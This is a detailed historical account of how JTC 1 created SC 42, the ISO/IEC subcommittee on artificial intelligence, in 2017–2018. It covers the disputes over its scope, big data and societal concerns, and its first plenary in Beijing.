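# The creation of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international standards committee on artificial intelligence

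## JTC 1 and its work on AI and big data before October 2017

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes international standards on artificial intelligence. It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information-technology committee of ISO and IEC, two organisations based in Geneva. JTC 1 voted to create it in October 2017, at a meeting in Vladivostok, and a dispute over its scope followed within weeks. By the time of the vote, JTC 1 had been defining AI terms for more than twenty years and had run a working group on big data for almost three.

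### How ISO, IEC and JTC 1 work

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish voluntary technical standards. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Their members are standards organisations, one per country, known as national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and SAC for China.

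ISO and IEC both covered computing. In 1987, ISO merged its computing committee with one of IEC's to form JTC 1 and make incompatible standards less likely, according to *JTC 1/SC 32*, JTC 1's history of one of its subcommittees. By October 2017, JTC 1 counted experts from 33 countries and 3,062 published standards.

A national body joins JTC 1 either as a participating member (P-member), which votes and is expected to take part, or as an observing member (O-member), which follows the work. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* gives more recent figures of 35 participants and 65 observers. Each national body has one vote, regardless of the country's size, and decides its position at home first. In the United States, the standards developer INCITS runs the advisory group that decides the country's positions for JTC 1. A draft becomes an International Standard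 if at least 75 percent of the national bodies casting a vote approve it, according to the foreword of JTC 1's first AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1995).

JTC 1 divides its field among subcommittees, which are standing bodies with their own scope, members, chair and secretariat. SC 27, for instance, covers IT security, and SC 32 covers data management. The members of a subcommittee are national bodies, while a working group consists of individual experts. National bodies nominate these experts, but under the Directives, the rulebook that ISO and IEC share, the experts act in a personal capacity. They write the drafts that the national bodies vote on.

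*A Proposal for a Revision of ISO Modula-2* (Kowarsch, 2020) describes how working groups operate from the point of view of someone hoping to start one. A national body requests the group, and at least four others must declare that they will take part. The group then has 36 months to produce its standard. After it finishes its projects, the parent committee either keeps it on standby or disbands it. Most working groups sit under a subcommittee, but a few report directly to JTC 1. JTC 1 can also set up a study group for a subject that is not ready for drafting. A study group investigates the subject and may propose projects, but does not write standards.

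A committee's secretariat is a national body that supplies the committee manager and administers documents, ballots and meetings. The chair leads the meetings and tries to bring the members to consensus. A subcommittee's secretariat nominates its chair, and the parent committee approves the choice. The secretariat and chair are both supposed to act internationally rather than for their own country, but the posts carry prestige. ANSI was secretariat of JTC 1 throughout this period, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Forms Two Working Groups on Big Data* (2015) presents that as part of "a long history of U.S. leadership". JTC 1's chair, Karen Higginbottom of Hewlett-Packard, was also American and served for nine years, until the end of 2017.

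JTC 1 can create a working group by its own resolution, but it needs outside approval to create a subcommittee, even if its members vote for it unanimously. Under ISO/IEC's Directives, the technical management board of the parent organisation must ratify the creation of a subcommittee. An ordinary committee has one parent, but JTC 1 has two, so it needs approval from both ISO's Technical Management Board (TMB) and IEC's Standardization Management Board (SMB). A joint recommendation of 2017, which both boards approved, made this explicit. The ballot paper on SC 42 that IEC (2017) sent to the SMB cites it as requiring both boards to ratify the scope of every new JTC 1 subcommittee. The requirement makes sense because a broad new scope can overlap with the work of ISO or IEC committees over which JTC 1 has no authority.

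### The AI vocabulary, 1995 to 2015

All of JTC 1's AI standards before 2017 were parts of one dictionary, ISO/IEC 2382. Work on it began around 1972 in the ISO committee that preceded JTC 1, and by 1999 it had 32 parts, each covering one area of computing (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

Part 28, from December 1995, covers the basic concepts of AI and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It has 25 pages and sorts its terms into four groups: general terms, knowledge representation, reasoning and problem solving, and expert systems. This is mostly how practitioners understood AI in the 1980s. Part 31, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1997), covers machine learning and includes groups of terms for learning techniques and learning strategies. Part 34, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 34* (1999), defines terms for neural networks, their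 components, connections and functions. JTC 1 left out part 29, on speech recognition and synthesis, when it listed its AI record in 2017, but that part appears in the list of parts in Squoring's *Installation and Administration*, a software manual.

Each entry in these documents has an index number and gives a term, any synonyms, and a definition in English and French. The number is the same in every language so translators can match the entries. Where usage conflicted, the editors looked for wording the majority could accept.

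The central entry in Part 28 defines artificial intelligence as the capability of a "functional unit" (a piece of hardware, software or both) to perform functions that people generally associate with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. ILNAS's *Technical Standardization in support of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a slide deck from Luxembourg's national body, reproduces the text. Two engineers who cite the entry can be sure they mean the same phrase, but they cannot use it to decide whether a given spam filter is AI, because the answer depends on what people associate with human intelligence, and that changes. The vocabulary also contains no test methods, performance thresholds or duties for developers, so there is nothing in it for a product to comply with. ISO/IEC's introduction warns of possible duplications and inconsistencies between parts, and acknowledges that a restricted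 application may need a narrower definition.

In 2015 JTC 1 merged the 32 parts of its vocabulary, including those on AI, into a single document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2015). The changes were largely editorial. They brought the entries into line with newer presentation rules but kept the 1995 definition of AI. So in 2017, several years into the commercial rise of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), JTC 1's official account of AI was still essentially one from the 1990s. JTC 1 did not set up a group to revise the whole vocabulary until November 2022.

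### From a study group to WG 9, Big Data

The big data work started later and involved more people. In 2011 JTC 1 passed a resolution that led SC 32 to start a study of "next generation analytics". According to JCC's *Big Data Creating Standards*, the study moved forward at SC 32's annual meetings in 2012 and 2013 but hardly at all between them. In June 2013, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public working group on big data. Wo Chang, NIST's digital data advisor, was one of its three chairs.

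In November 2013, JTC 1 met in Perros-Guirec, France, and voted unanimously to create a Study Group on Big Data, with Chang as convenor (the equivalent of a chair). ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Holds 28th Plenary Meeting in France* (2013) lists the group's tasks: review existing standards, define key terms, assess what standards were needed, and report back within a year.

NIST clearly influenced the JTC 1 study group. A post in the Research Data Alliance's *Big Data Infrastructure Working Group (BDI-WG)* describes the NIST architecture as the product of a mostly American community, and the study group as the way to bring in Europe and Asia. The group's first meeting, in San Diego in March 2014, drew 42 participants from 10 countries. A Korean account of the event, *제1차 JTC1 SGBD 회의* (2014), reports that its two-day open workshop was largely devoted to NIST's results.

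The study group delivered its report on time, and in November 2014, in Abu Dhabi, JTC 1 set up Working Group 9 on Big Data. Chang stayed on as convenor. WG 9 reported directly to JTC 1 rather than through a subcommittee. Its terms of reference, in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *WG 9 Big Data*, put foundational standards first, namely a vocabulary and a reference architecture on which other groups could build. WG 9 could write further standards only if no other JTC 1 group could. It met six times between April 2015 and December 2016, in cities including Bremen and Beijing, and by mid-2016 it had active experts from nine countries, including China, Germany, Japan and the United States.

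Its programme consisted of a vocabulary and a five-part architecture. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee on IT Seeks Global Experts for Working Group* (2016) gives the planned dates below but does not list part 5.

| Project | Type | Content | Planned publication, as of June 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 20546 | International Standard | Overview and vocabulary | October 2018 |
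| ISO/IEC 20547-1 | Technical report | Framework, and how to apply the architecture | May 2018 |
| ISO/IEC 20547-2 | Technical report | Use cases and the requirements derived from them | May 2019 |
| ISO/IEC 20547-3 | International Standard | The reference architecture itself | May 2019 |
| ISO/IEC 20547-4 | International Standard, with SC 27 | Security and privacy | May 2019 |
| ISO/IEC 20547-5 | Technical report | Standards roadmap | – |

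A technical report provides information and does not set requirements. None of the six documents had been published by October 2017. Part 2 was the first to be published, in early 2018, well ahead of its planned date.

### What a big data reference architecture contains

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2019), the vocabulary that WG 9 had begun, characterises big data by volume (size), velocity (how fast data arrive), variety (the range of types and sources) and variability (how much these characteristics change over time). A traditional relational database keeps data in tables with a fixed structure, and it works poorly when the data are very large and often lack such a structure. The usual solution is to spread storage and computation over many machines, which introduces many new components for standards to describe.

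A reference architecture describes that machinery in general terms, without naming products. Part 3 of 20547 describes roles (who takes part), activities (what they do), functional components (the technology that does it) and the relations among them. In NIST's version, which was the starting point, a data provider supplies the data. An application provider collects and prepares them, runs the analysis and presents the results to a data consumer, who uses them. A framework provider supplies the computers, the storage and the software that splits a job across machines. A system orchestrator sets the requirements for the whole system.

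WG 9 gave security and privacy a part of their own, as a "fabric" that applies to every role, activity and component, because they do not belong to any single one. A hospital that pools patient scans, for example, has to control access when it collects the scans, when it stores them and when it releases a result, and securing the database covers only storage.

WG 9 used individual use cases to work out what the architecture had to support. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture — Part 2* (2018) records each use case on a common template, with headings for the current solution and the characteristics of the data, and derives general requirements from them. Part 1 explains how to fit the general architecture to a particular problem.

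Machine learning connects big data to AI. A programmer writes the rules for an expert system, whereas a machine learning procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters step by step until its outputs fit a set of examples. A model with millions of parameters generally needs a great many examples, or it will fit the training examples and fail on new ones. The roles in WG 9's architecture cover gathering, cleaning and storing these examples and delivering them to the processors that do the training. Training is a kind of analysis, which is one step in the application provider's work. In the justification for SC 42 that IEC circulated in October 2017, JTC 1 also linked recent advances in AI to the large amounts of data and computing power then available.

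Still, the two fields overlap more in infrastructure than in subject. Plenty of big data work, such as counting transactions, involves no machine learning, and none of WG 9's project titles mentions AI. It was reasonable to ask whether the programme belonged in an AI committee, where JTC 1 wanted to put it.

### AI work elsewhere by mid-2017

In August 2016 JTC 1 set up a group on emerging technology and innovation, JETI, within its advisory group, to look one to three years ahead and recommend what work to start. In July and August 2017 JETI surveyed 13 of JTC 1's subcommittees and working groups about AI and autonomous systems. ILNAS reports that 43 percent of participants thought they already had AI-related work items, and that the survey found 12 relevant projects, current or planned. The topics included interoperability, security, privacy, risk analysis, traceability and ethics.

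These numbers are rough. The 43 percent figure probably counts individual answers, since no whole number of bodies out of 13 makes 43 percent, and respondents judged for themselves what was "related to AI". But the numbers suggest that AI had begun to come up in several committees with nobody in charge of it. JETI recommended that JTC 1 start standards work on both AI and autonomous systems.

Individual projects are harder to date, and some of the following may have come after the Vladivostok vote. By February 2018 ILNAS had listed a proposal in SC 32 to add deep learning to the multimedia extensions of SQL, the standard database language. ISO's committee on statistical methods, TC 69, had three proposals on big data analytics, including one on checking models against data not used to train them.

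The dates are firmer outside ISO and IEC. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, launched a global initiative on ethical considerations in AI and autonomous systems in April 2016. Its main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*. In July 2017 the IEEE added an initiative on "symbiotic autonomous systems", which also covered ethical, legal and social questions. ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, had a focus group on data processing and management from the same month, with one team on security, privacy and trust. That group dealt with data rather than AI, and ITU-T's group on machine learning for 5G networks dates only from January 2018. The IEEE therefore had more than a year's start on JTC 1 in the ethics of AI. By October 2017, JTC 1's national bodies were voting on their first two proposals for AI standards since the vocabularies, one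 on terminology and one on a framework for machine learning.

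## The decision in Vladivostok, October 2017

JTC 1 held its 32nd plenary in Vladivostok from 2 to 6 October 2017, shortly before IEC's general meeting in the same city. More than 80 experts from 18 countries attended, according to JTC 1's press release, and AI came up repeatedly in their presentations and reports.

The fullest account of the discussion is in *情報技術の国際標準化と日本の対応* (2018), the annual report of IPSJ, the society that runs Japan's side of JTC 1's work. It records that JETI urged JTC 1 to start on AI quickly and that the United States proposed a new subcommittee. The delegations voiced many opinions, which the report does not describe. Few countries were reluctant, and the delegations agreed on a subcommittee with an American secretariat and an American-nominated chair.

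This was quick by JTC 1's standards, as AI went straight from JETI's initial investigation to a subcommittee. Big data had spent a year in a study group and almost three more in a working group. At the same plenary, 3D printing got a working group after a year of study, though Japan and Sweden still suggested that existing committees on additive manufacturing and health informatics should do the work.

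### Resolution 12

JTC 1 recorded the decision in Resolution 12, which IEC attached to its ballot paper. The resolution's opening clause creates "a Systems Integration entity" in the form of Subcommittee 42, titled "Artificial Intelligence".

SC 42's scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", followed by two tasks. The first was to be the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's AI programme, so SC 42 would write standards and promote the work. The second was to guide other committees in JTC 1, ISO and IEC that were developing AI applications. A committee on health informatics, for example, would keep its medical standards and could take common terms and methods from SC 42.

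JTC 1 neither defined AI in the scope nor excluded anything from it. The scope on ISO's form for new subcommittees is supposed to define the limits of the field precisely, but "the area of Artificial Intelligence" does little to define them. JTC 1's official definition of AI didn't clarify them either, because it still depended on what people associate with human intelligence.

JTC 1 left SC 42 to decide its own structure at its first meeting, but recommended four topics:

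- **Foundational standards**, such as the terms and concepts that other standards rely on.
- **Computational methods**, the techniques AI systems use to produce their results, including machine learning.
- **Trustworthiness**, or whether people have good reason to rely on a system, which depends on things like its security and robustness.
- **Societal concerns**, meaning effects on people and society, such as algorithmic bias and risks to human safety.

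Resolution 12 contains only the four labels, and the last two are hard to separate. Bias, for example, is a societal concern, but it also affects whether anyone should trust a system. By January 2019 SC 42 had placed its report on bias under its trustworthiness group, according to a slide presentation by Diab (2019).

JTC 1 had recommended work on AI's social effects, but its press release did not mention this. The release gave only technical examples of what the subcommittee would consider: terminology, reference architecture, security, fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth), machine learning and risk mitigation. ANSI's announcement in December repeated the list and also left out the work on social effects.

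In the next clauses, JTC 1 gave the committee's secretariat to the United States (ANSI) and named Wael William Diab as chair. It told its own secretariat to invite national bodies to join and to set up the committee with ITTF, the office through which ISO and IEC staff support JTC 1.

Two clauses concern China. JTC 1 noted that China was interested in a vice-chair position through ISO's twinning process, which pairs a member from a developing country with a more experienced one. It also noted that China had offered to host the first meeting. Noting China's interest did not grant it the post, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists no vice-chair among SC 42's current or previous officers. The last clause recommends assigning the two AI proposals then on ballot to SC 42 if they passed.

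The vote was unanimous. JTC 1 listed 18 national bodies as approving the resolution. Nine were European: Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Six came from Asia and the Pacific: China, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Australia. The other three were the United States, Canada and South Africa.

Sources differ slightly on attendance. IPSJ counts 19 countries and about 82 people, while ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2-6 October 2017, Vladivostok, Russia* lists 20 countries, the 18 above plus Indonesia and the Netherlands. One or both of the extra countries may have been observing members, which the list includes but which do not vote. JTC 1 had 33 participating members at the time, so the 18 were a little over half of those entitled to vote.

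### What a systems integration entity does

"Systems integration" is JTC 1's term for a way of organising standards work. A committee traditionally starts by specifying a product or component. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Systems Integration Facilitation (SIF)* (2024) describes a top-down alternative that starts with the whole system or its architecture. The committee in charge then works out which standards the system needs and which groups should write them. JTC 1 set out the procedure in Standing Document 24, the guidelines that Resolution 12 cites.

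AI suited this approach because the expertise was spread across committees. SC 27 had the security specialists and SC 32 the database specialists, and neither committee reported to SC 42, so SC 42 had to coordinate as well as write its own standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Leveraging JTC 1 expertise* lists what such work involves: agreeing on terms that every group can use, finding partners inside and outside JTC 1, and planning the structure and progress of the work with them.

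The entity had no power to make anyone cooperate, however. JTC 1's remedy was a facilitator from outside the entity, who attends its meetings, notes conflicts with other groups, reports good practice and recommends action to JTC 1. The facilitators' group started in 2016 with ten participants and had to write its own job description. According to IPSJ, JTC 1 began using Standing Document 24 during the 2017 financial year and was already short of facilitators. SC 42 was therefore taking on a role that JTC 1 was still learning to manage.

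SC 42 worked with other committees mostly through liaisons, which are formal links for exchanging documents and representatives. By September 2020 it had more than 30, including links with committees on intelligent transport, health informatics and robotics, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020). It also shared a working group with SC 40, which covers IT governance.

SC 42 was the "focus" for AI, but it did not have exclusive rights to its four topics. The facilitators' best-known recommendation concerned trustworthiness, which several JTC 1 groups were working on. JTC 1 eventually created a separate working group, WG 13, for trustworthiness.

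### The case JTC 1 made for the subcommittee

Lisa Rajchel of ANSI, JTC 1's secretary, signed the application for ratification on 19 October 2017, and IEC circulated it to its management board the next day.

JTC 1 began its short justification with its 20-year record in AI, which consisted of the vocabularies. It then argued that the number of products and services using AI effectively had grown over the previous decade, helped by abundant data and computing power, so more organisations wanted standards. Countries and regulators had also begun to take an interest. With AI spreading to more fields and new regulation possible, JTC 1 wrote, "now is the time to address AI standardization".

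JTC 1 expected the standards to help people communicate about AI, support the acceptance of approaches on which later work could build, and address the concerns of governments and society. It considered new standards necessary for "widespread acceptance and use of AI in global society". This wording treats public concern largely as an obstacle to adoption. Because the standards were expected to address societal concerns, those concerns were also a natural part of the programme.

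The argument is plausible but thinly supported, since JTC 1 gave no figures and named no regulator. JTC 1 also did not mention the resources a secretariat would need, which applicants are supposed to consider when filling in the form. To meet the form's requirement of at least five members that intend to take an active part, JTC 1 listed the 18 that had approved the resolution, although voting for a committee takes much less effort than sending experts to it.

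JTC 1 cited only JETI's investigation as evidence of the current state of AI. (JETI's history dates the group to JTC 1's November 2016 plenary, slightly later than the August date given above.) Besides its summer survey of JTC 1's own groups, JETI had collected examples of national AI strategies, industry collaborations and open-source projects, and described applications such as autonomous vehicles. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Emerging Technology and Innovation (JETI)* (2025) credits the group's "technology trend report" on AI with helping to establish SC 42.

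Outsiders had little chance to check that report. According to an ITU document, JTC 1 resolved in November 2018 that the contents of such reports should not be public until it had decided whether and how to take the work forward. IEC attached only the form and Resolution 12 to its ballot, so the board members were given only JTC 1's summary of JETI's findings.

### The claim that nobody else was doing the work

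The form calls for a survey of similar work in other bodies, including relevant national standards, but JTC 1 listed no standards. It pointed to JETI's examples and promised that SC 42 would look for existing documents to adopt, including consortium specifications, which JTC 1 can put directly to a vote of national bodies. It then wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, "nothing is being developed that would overlap with the work of the SC".

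The claim that there was no overlap was wrong, at least on societal concerns. These were one of SC 42's four topics, and the IEEE's ethics initiative, already 18 months old, was working on them. JTC 1 could have argued instead that its work would be different, or that two organisations could usefully cover the same ground.

The claim is more accurate for ITU-T. Only one team in its focus group on data worked on anything close to SC 42's trustworthiness topic, and the rest of the group's work was closer to WG 9's. ITU-T's machine learning group did not yet exist when JTC 1 submitted the form.

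JTC 1 clearly knew that the IEEE and ITU-T mattered, because the same form lists them as bodies with which SC 42 should cooperate. Applicants have every reason to write "no overlap" in the box about similar work elsewhere, and JTC 1 most likely did so without looking very hard.

In its 2020 business plan, SC 42 still named emerging standards organisations and consortia that might duplicate its work as one of its challenges from 2019. The plan lists eight external organisations with an approved liaison to SC 42, including ITU but not the IEEE.

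### Big data as a fifth topic

The form also differs from Resolution 12 on the proposed work of SC 42. JTC 1 added the current work programme of WG 9 on big data to the four recommended topics.

The fifth topic on Rajchel's form came from Resolution 13, which JTC 1 passed separately in Vladivostok to move WG 9's programme to SC 42, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The form combines the two decisions. IEC's ballot paper did not include Resolution 13, so a board member who compared the two attachments would have found a fifth topic that the attached resolution did not cover.

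WG 9's big data programme also came with drafts, editors and publication dates, whereas SC 42 had yet to propose any projects under the heading "trustworthiness". JTC 1's justification for SC 42 mentions data only as something that had made recent advances in AI possible, and does not explain why an AI committee should take over general standards on big data.

### Wael William Diab and the AI "ecosystem"

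According to a biography published by ITU, Diab had worked in computer networking at Cisco and then Broadcom, and had long been involved with the IEEE. He had been vice-chair of its Ethernet working group since 2008 and was a member of its Standards Board. He had also won awards for helping to develop energy-efficient Ethernet, which saves power when a network link is idle. By the time he became chair of SC 42, he was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

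His IEEE background makes the "no overlap" claim look odder still, although it was Rajchel who signed the form.

Diab argued for SC 42 on the basis of its broad scope, telling ANSI in January 2018 that it was the first standards committee "looking at the full AI IT ecosystem". He expected AI to matter in everything from consumer products to industrial equipment. ISO's *The new frontier for artificial intelligence* reports his reasoning that wide adoption of AI depends on many aspects of the technology, so standards work has to consider all of them.

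An Ethernet standard mainly has to ensure that one company's network card works with another's switch, and engineers can test whether it does. A hospital considering a diagnostic program also wants to know whether the training data resemble its own patients, how often the program is wrong and who is responsible for the result. A standard for exchanging files between programs does not cover these questions. Diab's remarks as chair in the 2020 business plan include similar examples, such as expert systems that support doctors and robots that work beside people. In both cases, the benefits depend on building in trustworthiness or safety from the start.

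This is a good argument for having one committee look at how the parts fit together. It is less useful for deciding what that committee should leave to others, since nearly anything that affects AI adoption could count as part of the ecosystem. But it offers a narrower claim than the one in the form, because SC 42 could still be the only body trying to cover everything even if others worked on ethics or data.

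### Was there a contest for the secretariat?

Resolution 12 gives no sign of a dispute over who would run SC 42. But eight months later, *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), an analysis for the think tank New America, reported that the choice of secretariat was "hotly contested" before ANSI won. Its sources for this were unnamed "people familiar with the process". It also said that China received the first meeting and a chair employed by Huawei "as a consolation of sorts".

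The post was attractive partly because, as Ding and colleagues point out, committees like SC 42 often lack staff and technical expertise, which gives the secretariat an important guiding role. That summer, China had published a national AI plan that aimed for leadership in various AI fields by 2030 and mentioned standards 24 times. The United States already had plenty of influence in JTC 1, and in Vladivostok the members chose another American, Phil Wennblom of Intel, to succeed Karen Higginbottom as its chair.

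National bodies could have competed for the secretariat even though the vote was unanimous. The vote shows that none of them opposed the final text, which covered the secretariat, the chair and China's offer to host together. The resolution does not describe the negotiations that led to it. Delegations often settle their differences before a vote, and a country that had wanted the secretariat could still have preferred this arrangement to having no committee.

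Ding and colleagues do not name the rival candidate, although their remark about a consolation implies China, and they give no details that anyone could check. They cite their sources only in the sentence about the secretariat, so it is unclear whether the sources or the analysts themselves considered the meeting and the chair a consolation. IPSJ, which represents a country that took part in the decision, mentions many opinions but no rival bid.

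The part about Diab is the weakest. According to IPSJ, the United States nominated him, and JTC 1's records list him under the American national body. China's interest in a vice-chair position also suggests that it did not regard the chair as its own. Still, China may well have found a chair who worked for Huawei easier to accept than one from, say, Intel, and the Americans may have chosen him partly for that reason. But no document from the plenary describes such a trade.

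Accounts from people apparently close to the contest for the secretariat make it believable that there was one, but the idea that Diab's appointment was meant to compensate China is still conjecture. ANSI still holds the secretariat, and ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

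## ISO's conditions and the first meeting in Beijing, November 2017 to May 2018

After the Vladivostok meeting, two boards had to ratify the proposal for SC 42. IEC's board, the SMB, had until 17 November 2017 to vote, and it approved the committee as JTC 1 had proposed it. ISO's board, the TMB, ratified the committee on 22 November, but on the condition that JTC 1 remove societal concerns and WG 9's work on big data, two of the five topics in the initial programme of work.

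### The TMB's objections

The TMB made this decision by correspondence in Resolution 125/2017, published in ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2017* (2017). It acknowledged that the SMB had already ratified the proposal, then cited "concerns raised by some TMB members" about the programme. The resolution does not name these members or explain their concerns, and no other public record seems to do so.

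ISO lists the national bodies of ten countries as TMB members in February 2017: China, France, Germany, Japan, Korea, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten countries approved SC 42 in Vladivostok. Matsumoto (2018), Japan's member of the board, lists 15 member countries for June 2018, 12 of which had approved it. The membership in November 2017 may have been slightly different. But unless the objections came only from the few members that had not approved SC 42, at least one country objected to a programme that its own JTC 1 delegates had supported weeks earlier. That would not be very surprising, since JTC 1 delegates deal with information technology and TMB members have to consider all of ISO's committees.

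The most likely reason for the objections is overlap with those committees. ISO already had a committee on the governance of organisations and guidance on social responsibility, ISO 26000, which the TMB reconfirmed on 5 December. Its statistics committee had its own proposals on big data analytics. None of this work belonged to JTC 1. The board may also have worried about the label "societal concerns" because JTC 1 had not said what it covered.

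The TMB did not change SC 42's title, scope, secretariat or chair. It also kept trustworthiness in the programme, which made the condition hard to apply because trustworthiness overlapped with societal concerns.

Heather Benko of ANSI became SC 42's committee manager, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. On 2 December 2017, the blog Shape of Code listed only seven member countries: Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States. The list did not yet include China, which was due to host the first meeting. In January 2018, ANSI published *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which advertised for American experts.

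### The Beijing plenary

SC 42 met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. By then it had 15 participating members and two observers. The meeting drew 87 delegates from 17 countries and passed 13 resolutions, according to ILNAS's *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), a presentation given the following month. The delegates came from large and small companies, research organisations and national standards bodies.

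ISO's conditions were the first item that ILNAS lists under discussion, and SC 42 devoted its first two resolutions to them.

In Beijing Resolution 1, SC 42 asked for WG 9's programme, basing the request on JTC 1's Resolution 13 from Vladivostok. It told its secretary to send the request to JTC 1 by 30 April.

In Beijing Resolution 2, SC 42 asked for societal concerns to be restored to its remit. It conceded that the term was "very broad" and could cover matters inside and outside JTC 1's scope. It approved a supporting paper, N 077, and asked JTC 1's secretary to forward the paper and the request to the TMB.

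N 077, titled "Consideration of Societal Concerns", made its case in two steps, as ILNAS summarises it. The paper pointed to work of this kind that JTC 1 was already doing: metrics for sustainable data centres, protection of security and privacy, and accessibility. It then gave three examples of what SC 42 might consider:

- **Algorithmic bias**, such as a recruitment program that systematically underrates applicants from one group.
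- **Human safety**, or how to design AI algorithms so that they do not endanger people.
- **AI eavesdropping**, which presumably meant devices such as smart speakers that listen to people without their knowledge.

This was a sensible answer to an objection about overlap. SC 42 argued that JTC 1 already handled some social effects of computing, and it chose examples that engineers can do something about, without claiming every social question about AI. A developer can measure a program's error rates for different groups, for instance, but cannot settle how a country should support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The argument was less useful for setting the limits of SC 42's work, because the three topics were only examples.

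### Two routes back into the programme

On 7 May, JTC 1's secretary moved the big data programme to SC 42 in consultation with the TMB's secretary, and JTC 1 disbanded WG 9, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). ILNAS describes the transfer as effective immediately and needing no further approval from ISO. SC 42 took direct responsibility for the projects, but at the end of May it was still deciding how to organise them.

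It is unclear why this was enough, since the TMB had explicitly excluded the programme in November. The condition may have applied only to SC 42's initial programme. In that case, once the subcommittee existed, JTC 1 could reassign work among its own groups, as it normally does. JTC 1 had already approved WG 9's projects, and the transfer changed who managed them.

Including societal concerns needed a formal decision, which the TMB made on 28 May by adopting Resolution 53/2018, again by correspondence. The resolution approved SC 42's request and "as a consequence, the inclusion of certain aspects" of societal concerns, as recorded in ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2018* (2018). The decision came sooner than some members expected, as ILNAS's presentation, dated 29 May, still listed it for June.

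The TMB did not say which aspects it meant. It probably meant those in N 077, because SC 42 had asked for the exclusion to end "in line with the explanations" in that paper. But the limits were still vague, so SC 42 could reasonably treat any social effect with a technical side as one of the "certain aspects", and a TMB member who disagreed would find little in the resolution to cite.

IEC told SC 42 that it did not need to act, because its original approval had included societal concerns, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 notes in a footnote. So for six months, the programmes that SC 42's two parent organisations had approved for it were different.

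The episode is also why sources give different dates for SC 42's creation. JTC 1 voted to create it in October 2017. ILNAS gives November, when the TMB ratified it, but SC 42's business plan dates the completion of ratification to May 2018.

### One working group and three study groups

SC 42 created four groups in Beijing. Three were study groups, which were to report to the second plenary in California in October.

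| Group | Convenor | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WG 1, foundational standards | Paul Cotton (Canada) | Write the two AI standards that JTC 1 had already approved |
| SG 1, computational approaches and characteristics of AI systems | Tangli Liu (China) | Study AI techniques, specialised systems such as computer vision, and how industry applies AI |
| SG 2, trustworthiness | David Filip (Ireland) | Study trust, risks, robustness and bias |
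| SG 3, use cases and applications | Fumihiro Maruyama (Japan) | Identify fields of application and collect representative examples |

Three of these groups correspond to topics that JTC 1 had recommended in Vladivostok. The fourth recommended topic, societal concerns, did not get its own group, most likely because the TMB had not yet agreed to it. SC 42 added a group on use cases instead.

SG 1 was to study techniques such as machine learning and automated reasoning and describe their properties. It also had to identify the computational methods and architectures behind existing systems, such as those that process language or images. SG 3 was to study AI in settings such as finance, health care, smart homes and autonomous cars. It had to describe its examples in WG 1's terminology and extend that terminology where necessary, which would also test whether the definitions were usable.

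### What SC 42 meant by trustworthiness

SG 2 had four things to investigate, besides proposing projects.

The terms of reference list transparency, verifiability, explainability and controllability as ways to establish trust. These properties concern whether people can learn how developers built a system, check that it meets its specification, get a reason for a particular output, and step in to stop it.

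**Engineering pitfalls, threats and risks.** SG 2 was to assess the typical ones for AI systems, along with techniques for reducing them.

**Ways to make systems perform well** covered robustness, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. A program that reads road signs is accurate if it usually identifies them correctly, robust if it still does so when a sign is dirty or partly hidden, and resilient if it recovers after a camera fails. Testing it on clean photographs therefore measures only its accuracy. SC 42 considered robustness important enough to appoint a special editor, Arnault Ioualalen of France, for a report on it.

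The goal was to minimise bias, including statistical bias in AI systems and bias in decisions that people make with AI's help. Statistical bias is systematic error, such as a credit model overestimating the risk of lending to one group because its training data include few loans to that group. If bank staff then follow the model's scores without question, their lending decisions will also be biased.

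All three of N 077's examples fit this remit. Algorithmic bias is named in it, human safety falls under safety, and eavesdropping is a matter of privacy and security. SC 42 was therefore asking the TMB for permission to work on these topics as societal concerns while telling SG 2 to study them as aspects of trustworthiness. If the TMB had refused, SC 42 could not have included them in its programme as societal concerns, but it could probably still have done most of the work under trustworthiness.

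SC 42 continued to handle trustworthiness and ethical and societal concerns together. Its 2022 overview of ethical and societal concerns came from its trustworthiness group, according to the committee's list of the group's projects.

### The first liaisons

ILNAS lists 16 liaisons within ISO and IEC. Nine were with other JTC 1 subcommittees, on subjects such as IT security, cloud computing and the internet of things. Others were with ISO committees on statistics, health informatics, robotics, blockchain and the governance of organisations. SC 42's work on big data and societal concerns was most likely to overlap with that of the statistics and governance committees, and the liaisons at least gave it a formal channel for dealing with this. The list omits SC 32, JTC 1's data management committee, even though SC 42 was about to take over the big data work.

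Outside ISO and IEC, the list has the IEEE, an AI task force, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations. Only the IEEE is marked as approved, and by 2020 it was no longer on SC 42's list.

### China's part in the meeting

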